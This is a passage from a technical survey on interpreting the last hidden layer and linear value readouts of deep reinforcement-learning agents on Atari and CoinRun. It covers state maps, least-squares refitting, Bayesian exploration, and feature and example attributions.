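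In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball can get above the wall and destroy many bricks from there. In three clusters, the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. Once it entered these clusters, it didn't leave until the tunnel was finished, and its value estimates rose as fewer bricks remained in the way. It then moved to clusters that differed in whether the ball was above or below the bricks. One of these came from a bug in the emulator that lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high values as states with a finished tunnel, which suggests that its features reflected what would happen next as well as what was on the screen.

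The Seaquest map is the most interesting one for the linear reading. The player commands a submarine that shoots enemies, collects divers and must surface for oxygen. Surfacing without a diver costs a life. The map separated states by oxygen level and by the number of divers on board. But having a diver did not raise the value estimates, which mostly followed oxygen and the number of enemies. So the features distinguished states with similar value estimates. A map coloured by value cannot show whether this difference affected the agent's choices, but it may have, since the agent had learned not to surface completely without a diver.

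The Seaquest agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. It never explored the bottom of the screen or collected more than two divers. Zahavy and colleagues attributed this to the rewards, because the player is rewarded immediately for shooting an enemy but is rewarded for rescuing divers only after collecting six and surfacing. Training also clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which removed most of the bonus for a rescue.

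Clipping also affected the values in Pac-Man. A bonus box worth 100 points sometimes appears in the maze, but states with a visible box had lower values than others. The clusters otherwise followed the number of pellets left and the agent's location. The agent visited the four corners for their bonus pellets in the same order and at about the same times in each game, so Zahavy and colleagues concluded that it had learned a policy based on location.

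The maps also helped with debugging. At the start of a game, the deep Q-network has no earlier frames to stack, so it fills the gaps with zeros. These opening states formed separate zones on the maps and had wrong value estimates. Zahavy and colleagues suggested repeating the first frame instead.

They also made the bolder claim that the network's hierarchical grouping of states explains its success. The maps don't establish this. Breakout itself has a digging phase and a phase with the ball above the wall, so any network that can distinguish the game's screens might produce similar clusters. Showing that the grouping causes good play would require comparing networks with and without it.

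### A smaller decision process built from the clusters

Picking out clusters by hand is slow, and people tend to find the patterns they expect. In an extended version of *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) automated this step. They described each state by its two map coordinates and its value estimate, then grouped the states with a version of k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest average. Their version also considered the states just before and after each one in the game, so that a cluster would cover unbroken stretches of play.

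Each cluster became one state of a much smaller decision process, called a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). An action in this process, called a *skill*, is a move from one cluster to another. Recorded games provided the average number of steps k each skill takes, the reward collected on the way and the probability of each move. The clusters' values then follow from a Bellman equation, in which a cluster's value is the expected reward on the way to the next cluster plus γᵏ times the next cluster's value.

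In terms of linear value approximation, this replaces 512 features with 15 to 25, each equal to 1 for the states in one cluster and 0 for all others. The weight on each feature is the value of its cluster. A person can read the whole model as a diagram, and the Breakout diagram recovered most of the structure that Zahavy and colleagues had found by hand.

They checked the models in several ways:

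- **Random clusters.** None of 10,000 models with randomly assigned clusters scored better on their evaluation criteria. This is a low bar, because random clusters ignore both time and value.
- **Values.** The SAMDP's values were very close to the network's own estimates, averaged within each cluster. This agreement was partly built in. Value was one of the three clustering coordinates, and closeness to the network's values was one of the criteria for choosing the model.
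- **Choices.** In most clusters, games in which the agent more often made the move that the SAMDP rated best also earned more reward. On separate test games, the SAMDP's preferred moves resembled those in the best games more than those in the worst.
- **Warnings.** A model built from 100 games raised an alarm in a new game when the agent's moves began to look more like those of its worst games than its best. Among 60 test games, those without an alarm had higher average scores than the full set, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pac-Man.

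Zahavy and colleagues presented the last result as a way to hand control to a human before things go wrong. The test used recorded games, so it shows that the alarms identified bad games, but not whether a human could have saved them. Still, the model had not seen these games, so this result is better evidence than the agreement on values.

### Turning readout weights into pictures

Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, changed the network to make its last layers easier to study. They gave each action 20 *keys*, learned points in the same 256-dimensional space as the features. Each key has a fixed return, usually between −25 and 25. The network takes the dot product of the features with every key, turns the results into probabilities with a softmax, and averages the fixed returns, weighted by these probabilities. The design resembles the categorical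 head in that each key is a readout weight vector and the network is linear from the features to the softmax.

They also trained a decoder to reconstruct the screen from the features. Because keys and features share a space, the decoder can turn a key into an image of what the network associates with, say, going right and earning 25. After 10 million frames, the network had higher training scores on all eight games they tried than their version of Double DQN, a refinement of the deep Q-network.

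For Ms. Pac-Man, the decoded keys showed yellow blobs in different places for different actions. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the network had memorized positions of Pac-Man and attached an action to each. To test how well the images explained the agent's choices, they chose actions by comparing the current screen with the decoded images, instead of comparing features with keys. The two methods picked the same action only about 31% of the time, so the images explain little of what the agent does. Annasamy and Sycara compared this figure with about 11% for random guessing among nine actions, but a fairer baseline is to always guess the agent's most common action. That would be right over 20% of the time, because three actions made up nearly 65% of the agent's choices.

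Annasamy and Sycara's behavioural tests were more informative. In Ms. Pac-Man, they placed an extra pellet next to a path that the agent had followed in training. The agent repeated the old path and left the pellet uneaten. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangle of aliens by shooting from the far left. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent still shot from the left and failed.

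They concluded that the features were shallow and that the agent had overfitted to the games it had seen. The agent's behaviour does show overfitting in these cases, though they ran only a few such tests, by hand, on a network of unusual design. It does not show that the features caused the overfitting, because the agent would also ignore the extra pellet if the layer represented it in a direction that the keys barely use.

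Their t-SNE maps also show that how separate the clusters appear depends on the observer and the training. The new network's states formed neat clusters around its keys, as expected, because training drew the states and keys together. The researchers judged the states of Double DQN hard to separate, whereas Zahavy and colleagues had described their own maps of ordinary deep Q-networks as "compact, well-separated".

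### The same layer in four algorithms

More recent work at this layer relies less on maps and more on measurements that researchers can check by changing the game. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) compared four algorithms on four Atari games, using the same network architecture for all four. The deep Q-network and QR-DQN, which has a quantile head, are value-based. A2C and PPO are actor-critic methods in which the policy and the value share the last hidden layer.

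Their method traces an output back to the screen in two stages. It first divides the output among the features of the last hidden layer, in proportion to their positive contributions, and keeps the smallest set of features that accounts for 90% of the total. It then traces each of these features back to the pixels and adds up the shares that fall on each object, such as the ball or the paddle. Beylier and colleagues call an object's average share over 50 screens the *attention* it receives. They repeated the measurement throughout training on the same screens.

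In Breakout, all four algorithms first shifted attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. Later, the two value-based algorithms ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, and the actor-critic algorithms with about 20%. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the value-based agents' scores fell almost to zero during training, while the actor-critic agents played about as well as before. Three other ways of tracing outputs back to pixels gave the same pattern of attention.

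The algorithms differed in their learning rules and settings as well as their outputs, so this result doesn't mean that a value readout makes a network fragile. Beylier and colleagues trace part of the gap to the stored past experience that the value-based methods learn from.

Zahavy and colleagues had noticed that the score display affected their networks' value estimates. They suggested that this might stop an agent from coping with Breakout's second wall of bricks, which looks the same as the first except for the score, and proposed training an agent without those pixels as a test. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, none of the four algorithms played measurably worse. They did not change the score itself, so the older idea could still be right, but the result shows that an agent's play need not depend on the pixels its network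 is sensitive to. Beylier and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Atrey and colleagues, which found that researchers had experimentally verified only 7% of such interpretations.

Attention also matched behaviour in a custom version of Pong. Beylier and colleagues added a second ball that earned no reward, and A2C agents continued to give it some attention. In trials where an agent could reach only one of the balls, it sometimes went for the unrewarded one.

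The method requires someone to list the objects in advance, and relations such as distance and speed are hard to label. It can show that a network's features depend on the bricks, but not whether they track how many bricks remain or where the gap in the wall is.

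## Refitting the final layer on learned features, from 2017

A map of the last hidden layer shows which states have similar features, but not whether those features are good enough to predict values. Because the readout is linear, one direct test is to freeze the encoder, replace the readout's weights with new ones fitted by least squares, and see whether the agent still plays well.

If the agent played well before the refit, good weights exist, because the trained readout is a weighted sum of the same features. The open question is whether regression on stored experience can find such weights, as it could for a linear learner with hand-made features, and whether it can find better ones than gradient descent did.

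Levine, Mankowitz and colleagues (2017) ran this test in *Shallow Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* and built a training method on it, the Least Squares Deep Q-Network (LS-DQN). The team included Zahavy and Mannor, who had mapped the same layer a year earlier. The paper confusingly calls the retrained output weights the "last hidden layer". A refit changes only those weights and leaves the 512 activations unchanged.

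### Two ways to solve for the weights

Both of their least-squares methods need a separate feature vector for each state–action pair, but a deep Q-network computes the same φ(s) for every action. Levine and colleagues therefore gave each action its own block in a longer vector, put φ(s) in the block of the chosen action and filled the rest with zeros. For the features (1, 0.5, 2) and two actions, this gives

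φ(s,left) = (1, 0.5, 2, 0, 0, 0) and φ(s,right) = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 2)

A single long weight vector, made of w_left followed by w_right, then produces both values.

The first method, least-squares temporal-difference learning for Q (LSTD-Q), jumps straight to the point where temporal-difference learning would settle. At that point the updates average to zero over the stored transitions:

average of φ(s,a) · (r + γ w·φ(s′,a′) − w·φ(s,a)) = 0

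where a′ is the action that the policy takes in s′. This equation is linear in w, so it can be rearranged as Aw = b, with

A = average of φ(s,a)(φ(s,a) − γφ(s′,a′))ᵀ and b = average of r · φ(s,a)

The second method is fitted Q-iteration (FQI). It uses the existing value estimates to compute a target for each transition, y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over next actions. It fits the weights to these targets by ordinary regression, so A is the average of φ(s,a)φ(s,a)ᵀ and b is the average of y · φ(s,a). A deep Q-network reduces the same squared error through many small gradient steps. Because the targets include the network's own estimates, an FQI refit depends on the readout it replaces.

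Neither method worked in its plain form. The matrices were ill-conditioned, so small changes in the data caused large changes in the weights, and the refitted agents played badly. Levine and colleagues suggested sparse features as a possible cause. By the end of training on Breakout, 96% of the features were zero. If a feature is zero in nearly every stored state, the regression has almost no data from which to set its weight. If the same features are zero in most states, the feature matrix also has a low rank, so its rows vary in few directions.

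Their remedy was to treat the trained weights as a Bayesian prior, a starting belief that the data can revise:

w = (A + λI)⁻¹(b + λw_trained)

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the solution leans towards the trained weights. For FQI, this formula minimizes the average squared error plus λ‖w − w_trained‖². Its effect is easiest to see along a single eigenvector of A, where the eigenvalue μ is the average squared size of the features in that direction. The new weight in that direction is

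(μ · w_regression + λ · w_trained) / (μ + λ)

With λ = 1, the regression determines 90% of the result if μ = 9 but only 1% if μ = 0.01, so the trained weights stay almost unchanged where the stored states carry little information. Ordinary ridge regression would pull them towards zero instead. Levine and colleagues preferred the trained weights because those weights retain information from experience no longer in the store.

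### Playing with refitted weights

To test refitting, Levine and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on the games Breakout and Qbert. Every 3 million steps they refitted the readout and let the agent play 20 games with the new weights. They then restored the old weights and continued training.

With LSTD-Q and λ = 1, the refitted readout outscored the trained one at 13 of 16 checkpoints on Breakout and 11 of 16 on Qbert. With λ = 10⁻⁷, where the data almost entirely determine the weights, it did so at only 2 of 16 on Qbert. On Breakout, the refit with this smaller λ scored far lower than the trained readout at some early checkpoints (5 points against 171 at one), but it outscored the trained readout at all of the last seven. The scores are noisy; the trained Breakout agent averaged 350 points at one checkpoint and 165 at the next.

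The late Breakout results are the paper's best evidence that learned features can support a newly fitted linear value function. On Qbert, regression on the stored data failed to recover weights as good as the trained ones. These failures don't show that the features were inadequate, because the trained readout played well on the same features.

The successes at λ = 1 are only limited evidence of what the learned features could support on their own, because an agent can play well after a refit that leaves its readout almost unchanged. In a separate Breakout analysis with that setting, the FQI solution differed from the trained weights by only about 0.03% of their length. Levine and colleagues also found that the refits closest to the trained weights performed best. Such small changes can still alter play, because the agent switches actions as soon as a different action's value becomes the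 highest.

### Refitting throughout training

After each refit, LS-DQN continues training from the new weights. Levine and colleagues trained for 50 million steps and refitted every 500,000 steps, using 1 million stored transitions and λ = 1. Before each refit, they recomputed the stored states' features with the current encoder, since features from older versions would not match the new weights. The table shows each agent's highest average score during training.

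| Game | DQN | DQN + LSTD-Q | DQN + FQI | Double DQN | Double DQN + FQI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 401 | 420 | 439 | 375 | 398 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 3,207 | 3,361 | 3,155 | 4,401 |
| Asterix | 6,012 | 13,704 | 13,637 | 15,150 | 16,270 |
| Qbert | 10,596 | 10,767 | 12,981 | 14,875 | 12,728 |
| Bowling | 42.4 | 61.2 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 80.8 |

Refitting raised the score in every case except Qbert with Double DQN, where it fell by about 14%. On Asterix, the deep Q-network's score crashed to zero late in training. The LSTD-Q version's score also crashed, but the FQI version's stayed steady. The scores without refits come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so differences in implementation may account for part of the gaps. Levine and colleagues also compared whole learning curves on three games and reported p-values below 10⁻¹⁵, but successive points on a learning curve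 are not independent, so the results are less certain than these p-values imply.

To find out why refits helped, Levine and colleagues took a network trained on Breakout and compared the exact FQI solution with Adam, a standard gradient method, applied only to the last layer. Adam's results depended heavily on how many transitions it used per step. At one early checkpoint, FQI gained 21 points over the trained network, while Adam, using batches of 32, lost 46 with the prior and 96 without it. With batches of 4,096, Adam came close to FQI. They therefore credited the improvement mainly to the large batch. The LS-DQN result is thus chiefly about optimization, because ordinary training with small batches leaves the readout slightly worse than the features allow.

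### Slow features and fast values

In LS-DQN, the encoder keeps training through the readout, so each refit also changes the errors that reach the encoder. *Two-Timescale Networks for Nonlinear Value Function Approximation* (Chung, Nath and colleagues, 2019) removes this dependence by using a network with two outputs on the same features. One output trains the encoder on a substitute task, such as predicting the next state. The other is the value readout, which can be trained by any linear method and sends no error back to the encoder.

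The encoder and the readout learn at the same time but at different speeds. Both step sizes shrink during training, and the ratio of the encoder's step size to the readout's tends to zero. Step sizes of 1/t for the encoder and 1/t^0.6 for the readout would satisfy this condition. The features then barely change while the readout settles, so the theory for fixed features applies again.

Chung's master's thesis of the same title (2019) states the resulting theorem. For a fixed policy, the encoder converges to a stable point of its own training objective, and the value weights converge to the temporal-difference fixed point for the final features. This restores the convergence guarantee that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved for fixed features. The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate values, because the substitute task may produce features that cannot represent them.

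The theorem also allows linearly dependent features, in which case infinitely many weight vectors satisfy the fixed-point equation. These vectors all give the same values, so the weight on any one feature may depend on the initial weights and the path training took.

In the implementation, Chung departed from the theorem by using constant step sizes, tuning them without enforcing the required ratio, and using rectifiers instead of the smooth functions the theorem requires.

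Chung tested the method on six tasks in which the agent follows a fixed policy and only predicts that policy's value. With a least-squares readout, the method was competitive on most of them. On Puddle World, a small navigation task, its error was less than half that of the next best method. It did worse on two classic control problems, Cartpole and Acrobot, until Chung changed the encoder's training task. No training task was best on every problem, not even predicting the next state, which Song and colleagues had justified for linear encoders.

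In one comparison, Chung fitted the same least-squares readout to the features of an encoder frozen at its random starting weights. Training the encoder reduced the error by an amount that varied between tasks. Without this control, a good refit could be due only to having a wide layer of arbitrary features.

Chung also let agents choose their own actions in Catcher, a game about catching falling apples with a paddle. The two-timescale agent improved much sooner than the deep Q-network, which caught almost nothing for a long time at the start. LS-DQN did not beat the deep Q-network. Chung suggested that its refits changed the last layer too abruptly and disturbed the training of the layers below.

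When the two-timescale agent learned from images, its average return climbed to almost 500 and then fell to around 100. Chung attributes the drop to the store of 200,000 transitions filling up with near-perfect play, so that each new regression lacked data on how to recover from unusual positions. The average return had stayed above 200 for more than a million steps, long enough to replace the whole store, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

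### Uncertainty about the weights

Least squares gives a single best set of weights, but the same calculation can also show how uncertain they are. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar (2018), in *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks*, replaced the readout of Double DQN with Bayesian linear regression. For each action a, they took the stored states in which the agent had chosen a, with feature matrix Φ_a and targets y. The weights then have a normal distribution with

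covariance C_a = (Φ_aᵀΦ_a/σ_ε² + I/σ²)⁻¹ and mean C_aΦ_aᵀy/σ_ε²

where σ_ε² is the assumed noise in the targets and σ² is the variance of the weights before any data. The mean is an ordinary ridge regression, with a pull towards zero instead of towards trained weights. The new element is the covariance, which gives the value of action a in state s a variance of φ(s)ᵀC_aφ(s). This variance is large if φ(s) points in a direction that the stored data rarely covered.

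The agent explores by Thompson sampling. It draws a weight vector for each action from the distribution, acts on the resulting values for a while, and then draws again. The agent sometimes tries an action with an uncertain value because it gets a high draw, which rarely happens for an action that is clearly bad. An ordinary deep Q-network explores by occasionally choosing an action at random, regardless of what it has learned about that action.

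The Bayesian agent scored higher than Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar's own Double DQN on all 15 Atari games they reported. Part of the gap comes from Double DQN's random moves. In Pong, Double DQN scored 18.82 during training but matched the Bayesian agent's perfect 21 when it made almost no random moves.

On Asterix, the Bayesian agent scored 58,400, about 3.6 times the best LS-DQN result. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar took this as a sign that the explicit uncertainty helps beyond fitting the last layer better. The evidence for that is weak, because the comparison covers one game and compares a run of 100 million steps with one of 50 million, and because, as they warned, unpublished details can greatly change an algorithm's behaviour.

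The variance covers only uncertainty in the weights and assumes the features are right. The encoder still trains by ordinary gradient steps towards a single set of parameters. Suppose it gives two different situations the same single feature, equal to 1, although their true values are 0 and 10. Let both variances in the formula be 1. After 99 observations, about half from each situation, the estimated value is about 5, with a variance of 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate is wrong by about 5 in both situations, and more data would reduce the variance without correcting the error.

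The regression also treats the bootstrapped targets as noisy measurements, so its variance does not account for systematic errors in the older value estimates used to compute those targets. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar proved bounds on how much reward their exploration methods lose, but the proofs assume that the optimal value function is exactly linear in given features.

### Refits and frozen encoders in 2025 and 2026

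Regularization has remained difficult. Komatsu (2025), in *Application of linear regression and quasi-Newton methods to the deep reinforcement learning*, extended LS-DQN to simulated robots with continuous actions, refitting the output weights of both the policy and the critic. Performance improved on at least some tasks, but Komatsu could not make the regularization small. The critic's weights were especially prone to diverge, so Komatsu regularized them towards zero instead of towards their trained values.

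The same difficulty arises without rewards or bootstrapping. In *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization*, Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) trained networks for ordinary regression and solved for the last layer after every encoder update. With small batches, the solution fitted each batch too closely and changed drastically from one to the next. Their remedy has the same form as the LS-DQN formula, with the previous weights as the prior. This suggests that much of the trouble with refitting comes from solving for many weights with limited data, whatever the targets are.

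Other recent experiments freeze the encoder before it has learned anything. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept the convolutional layers at their random starting weights and trained the later layers. On Breakout, agents learned to play competently when random repetition of their actions was introduced gradually, but did not learn when it was at full strength from the start.

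*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) compares frozen and trained encoders with the same starting weights on Pong. On ordinary screens, no agent with a frozen encoder reached a score of 18 within 50 million steps. On centred screens, agents with frozen encoders reached it in 1.4 to 2.3 times as many steps as agents with trained encoders. Each setting had one run per encoder. Presenting the input suitably can therefore provide some of the benefit that people usually credit to learned features. More than one layer trained on top of the random features, so neither experiment is a pure test of linear values.

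Refitting the readout keeps the features fixed, so it cannot measure what further training of the features would add. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) isolates this contribution in a theoretical analysis. It compares a full training update with one that changes only the readout. Both use the same starting weights, data and targets, so any difference in error comes from changes to the hidden weights.

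### Sufficient features and meaningful features

When a refit succeeds with little help from the trained weights, the features are sufficient for a linear value function, at least for the policy and the kinds of state that the test covered. This doesn't show that the network's own readout uses them the same way. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), a study of networks that learn modular addition, makes this distinction. The researchers fitted a new ridge readout at each stage of training without installing it in the network, and noted that what it extracts can differ from what the network's own readout predicts.

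Refitting the final layer can help to locate a fault. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied small agents that ranked two values in the wrong order. It froze the encoder and fitted a new linear readout to see whether the reversal persisted, and also fitted a small non-linear network to the same features. If the linear readout fails and the non-linear one succeeds, the features contain the information, but not in a form that a weighted sum can use.

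A good fit may also come from something trivial that correlates with value. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) checked for this when fitting linear value probes to frozen robot policies that take images and language as input. It fitted the same kind of probe to random projections, trained separate baselines on the task's identity and on the robot's progress, and tested the probes on tasks absent from the fitting data. LS-DQN had no comparable controls, so its refits don't show how well much simpler features would have predicted value.

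Refitted weights are also an unreliable measure of how much each feature contributes. If two features are always equal, the data can determine only the sum of their weights. Splitting a combined weight of 2 into 2 and 0 or into 1 and 1 gives the same values but different contributions. The LS-DQN prior fixes the split by preserving the difference between the two trained weights, so the split comes from the network's earlier training rather than the regression.

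Refitting can't show that a single feature has a meaning. Rotating the feature space mixes the features but leaves every value unchanged if the weights rotate to match. A refit on the rotated features finds exactly those weights, even with the prior, as long as the trained weights rotate too. An encoder with separate features for the ball, the paddle and the gap in the wall would therefore get exactly the same refit score as one that mixed the three by rotation.

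## Attributing a value to single features and to past experience

Refitting the readout tests the last hidden layer as a whole. To explain why an agent gives one state a high value, an analyst has to divide that value into parts. With a linear readout, the analyst can divide it among the state's features or among the past experiences that determined the readout's weights.

### Contributions, baselines and removed units

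Together with the constant b, the contributions wᵢφᵢ(s) add up to the value exactly, but each one compares its feature with zero, which may be a poor comparison. Suppose that a feature has a weight of 3 and stays close to 10 in every state of a game. It contributes about 30 to every value and may top the list for every state, but it cannot explain why one state is worth more than another. Comparing the state with a *baseline* s₀ solves this:

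V(s) − V(s₀) = Σ wᵢ(φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s₀))

The constant cancels, and so does any feature that is the same in both states. The average features of many states can also serve as the baseline. The right baseline depends on the question. In Seaquest, a full oxygen tank might contribute a lot relative to an average state but almost nothing relative to the state one step earlier.

Functions that are not simple sums need a more general method. Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure how much the output changes when one feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies them to the features of the state itself. The baseline is the predicted return with no features known, and the Shapley values add up to the difference between this baseline and the full prediction. The method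 explains the predicted return, the actual return and the agent's action separately. For a linear readout, if unknown features take their average values, learning feature i changes the sum by wᵢ times its distance from its average, whatever the order. The contribution relative to the average state is therefore the Shapley value.

Setting a unit of the last hidden layer to zero lowers V(s) by exactly wᵢφᵢ(s), the unit's contribution, so measuring the drop only checks the arithmetic. To test whether the agent's behaviour depends on the unit, an analyst can hold the unit at zero, or at its average, while the agent plays and see whether the score changes. The contribution alone cannot show this, because a feature may add the same amount to the value of every action.

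Even this test can mislead, because setting one unit to zero leaves the other features unchanged, which can create a combination that no screen in the game would produce. In an actor-critic agent with a shared encoder, removing a unit also directly changes the policy's outputs, so a lower score may have nothing to do with the value estimate.

### The same value in other coordinates

A deeper problem is that the contributions depend on the choice of coordinates. For any invertible matrix M,

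w·φ = (M⁻ᵀw)·(Mφ)

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. Replacing the features φ with Mφ and the weights w with M⁻ᵀw therefore leaves every value unchanged. Take M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which replaces the first feature with the sum of both and keeps the second as it is:

| | Features | Weights | Contributions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (6, 1) | 7 |
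| After applying M | (3, 1) | (3, −2) | (9, −2) | 7 |

The second feature is the same quantity in both rows, with the same activation of 1, but its contribution changes from 1 to −2. The new first feature already includes it with a weight of 3, which is 2 too much, so its own weight has to be −2. A feature's contribution is therefore defined only relative to the other features. Changing the baseline doesn't remove this dependence, because differences between features transform in the same way.

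There is a good reply to this for networks with rectified units, φᵢ = max(0, zᵢ), where zᵢ is the unit's weighted sum of inputs. For Mφ to be a layer of rectified units too, M would have to satisfy

M · max(0, z) = max(0, Mz) for every z

Let z be 1 in position j, −t in position k and 0 elsewhere. Row i of the equation is then mᵢⱼ = max(0, mᵢⱼ − t·mᵢₖ), where mᵢⱼ is an entry of M. This must hold for every positive t, so no entry can be negative, and if mᵢⱼ is positive, mᵢₖ must be zero. Each row of M therefore has a single non-zero entry, which is positive. Such a matrix can only reorder the units and multiply them by positive constants. Neither operation changes a unit's contribution, because doubling a unit's activation halves its weight. The matrix in the table does not satisfy the equation, because the sum of two rectified units generally bends in two places as the input varies, while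 a single rectified unit can bend in only one.

So the units of a rectified layer are not an arbitrary choice of axes, and their contributions are well defined. But a unit is active whenever its weighted sum is positive, and unrelated situations can make it positive. If a unit responds both to low oxygen and to a nearby enemy, its contribution can be computed exactly but doesn't always mean the same thing.

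### Object detectors in a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, attributed an agent's value estimates to individual features, then tested their interpretation by editing the network. The agent plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, where it must get past enemies, lava and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. The coin is the only reward, so the value is the agent's estimated probability of finishing the level, discounted for time.

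The network has five convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers of 256 and 512 units. A final linear layer computes the value and nine scores for the policy, so the value is exactly linear in the 512 units. But Hilton and colleagues worked at the third convolutional layer, because interpretable features were much harder to find in the other layers.

The path from that layer to the value is not linear, so they could not simply multiply activations by weights. They used a method called *integrated gradients*. If a is the list of activations at the chosen layer and F is the rest of the network, then V = F(a). The method raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up how much each one changes the value along the way. The attribution to activation i is

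aᵢ · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

The attributions add up to V − F(0). At the last hidden layer, the derivative is the weight wᵢ and F(0) is the constant b, so the formula gives the ordinary contribution. At earlier layers, the attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to a, which here is a straight line.

They then compressed the layer's 32 channels into a few directions with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the data as a sum of non-negative parts. Most directions were close to single channels. This fits the argument that rectified units single out their own axes, although the non-negativity constraint may favour single channels anyway. They labelled each direction by looking at the parts of the screen that activated it most. Some directions detected buzzsaws, coins or enemies moving left. The coin direction also responded to a white square in the top left corner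 of the screen, which appears when the agent moves right at full speed. The feature therefore does not have a single meaning, although later layers can distinguish the two by position because coins never appear in the left half of the screen.

The attributions explained some brief errors in the value. In one frame the value jumped from 95% to 98% because a yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. In another it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent's own image activated the buzzsaw feature.

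To test the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights of the following layer so that it no longer received a given direction. They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

| Percentage of levels failed due to | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
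| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mostly caused the failures that its label predicts. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right probably fits this pattern too, because enemies can turn round. But the labels are incomplete. Removing the buzzsaw feature had only about 39% of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible, and repeated editing could not raise this above roughly 50% without harming the agent's other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

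The failure rates are also better evidence about the policy than about the value, because both use the edited layer but the policy picks the actions. The test confirms that the feature detects buzzsaws and that the agent relies on it to avoid them, but it does not measure how much the feature contributes to the value.

Some of those contributions were puzzling. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. Hilton and colleagues' best guess was that the network splits credit arbitrarily between correlated features. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. An analyst who saw the −1% might wrongly conclude that the network treats long walls as a danger.

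### What the earlier layer implies for the last one

The value splits exactly into contributions from single units at the last hidden layer, but the features that Hilton and colleagues could name were four layers earlier. They found the features of the later convolutional layers hard to decipher, because these seemed to be mixtures of combinations of objects. Their published interfaces cover only the convolutional layers, so they don't show what the 512 units of the last hidden layer represent.

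There is some reason to expect mixtures there too. A buzzsaw hardly matters unless it is in the agent's way, and a weighted sum cannot express this unless one of the features already combines the buzzsaw with the agent's path. Features simple enough to name therefore need further non-linear processing, which probably combines several objects, before a weighted sum can turn them into a value. One way around this is to trace each last-layer feature back to the screen, as Beylier and colleagues' method does.

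Hilton and colleagues had reduced the number of convolutional layers from 12 to 5, which concentrated the object detectors in one layer. Two researchers judged on average 20% of the features interpretable in networks trained on only 100 levels, compared with 84% in networks trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective and the raters could partly guess which network they were looking at, so the exact percentages mean little. But the difference is large, which is a reason for caution when interpreting features in agents trained on games that barely vary.

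Features that already have names don't need to be labelled. In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) fitted a linear or quadratic value estimator to the state features of a small taxi game. The quadratic version can also attribute value to pairs of features. They identified having the passenger on board as a subgoal. The weights belong to this separate estimator, which they used to shape the agent's rewards.

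### Explaining a value by similar states

Explanations by example avoid the need to name features. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that if training penalizes the squared size of the final layer's weights and has converged, the output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. For a value readout fitted by ridge regression, the proof takes three lines. The weights minimize

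(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·φᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where φᵢ are the features of the i-th stored state and yᵢ is its target. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

w = Σ αᵢφᵢ, with αᵢ = (yᵢ − w·φᵢ)/(λn)

The value of any state s is therefore

V(s) = Σ αᵢ · φᵢ·φ(s)

A stored state whose features resemble those of s raises V(s) if its target was higher than its fitted value, and lowers V(s) if its target was lower.

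Yeh and colleagues used this on image classifiers. One network misclassified 12 of 181 test images of antelopes as deer. For all 12, the strongest evidence against "antelope" included the same four training images. These images contained antelopes, but their labels named another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. The examples helped identify a fault in the data that a list of feature contributions would be unlikely to reveal.

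The shares can be misleading because they depend on the errors that remain after fitting. Suppose two stored states have the same single feature, equal to 1, with targets 0 and 10. With λ = 0.25, the fitted value is 4, made up of −8 from the first state and +12 from the second. Lowering λ to 0.01 on the same data raises the value only to about 5, but the shares become about −247.5 and +252.5, which are more than 20 times as large and nearly cancel.

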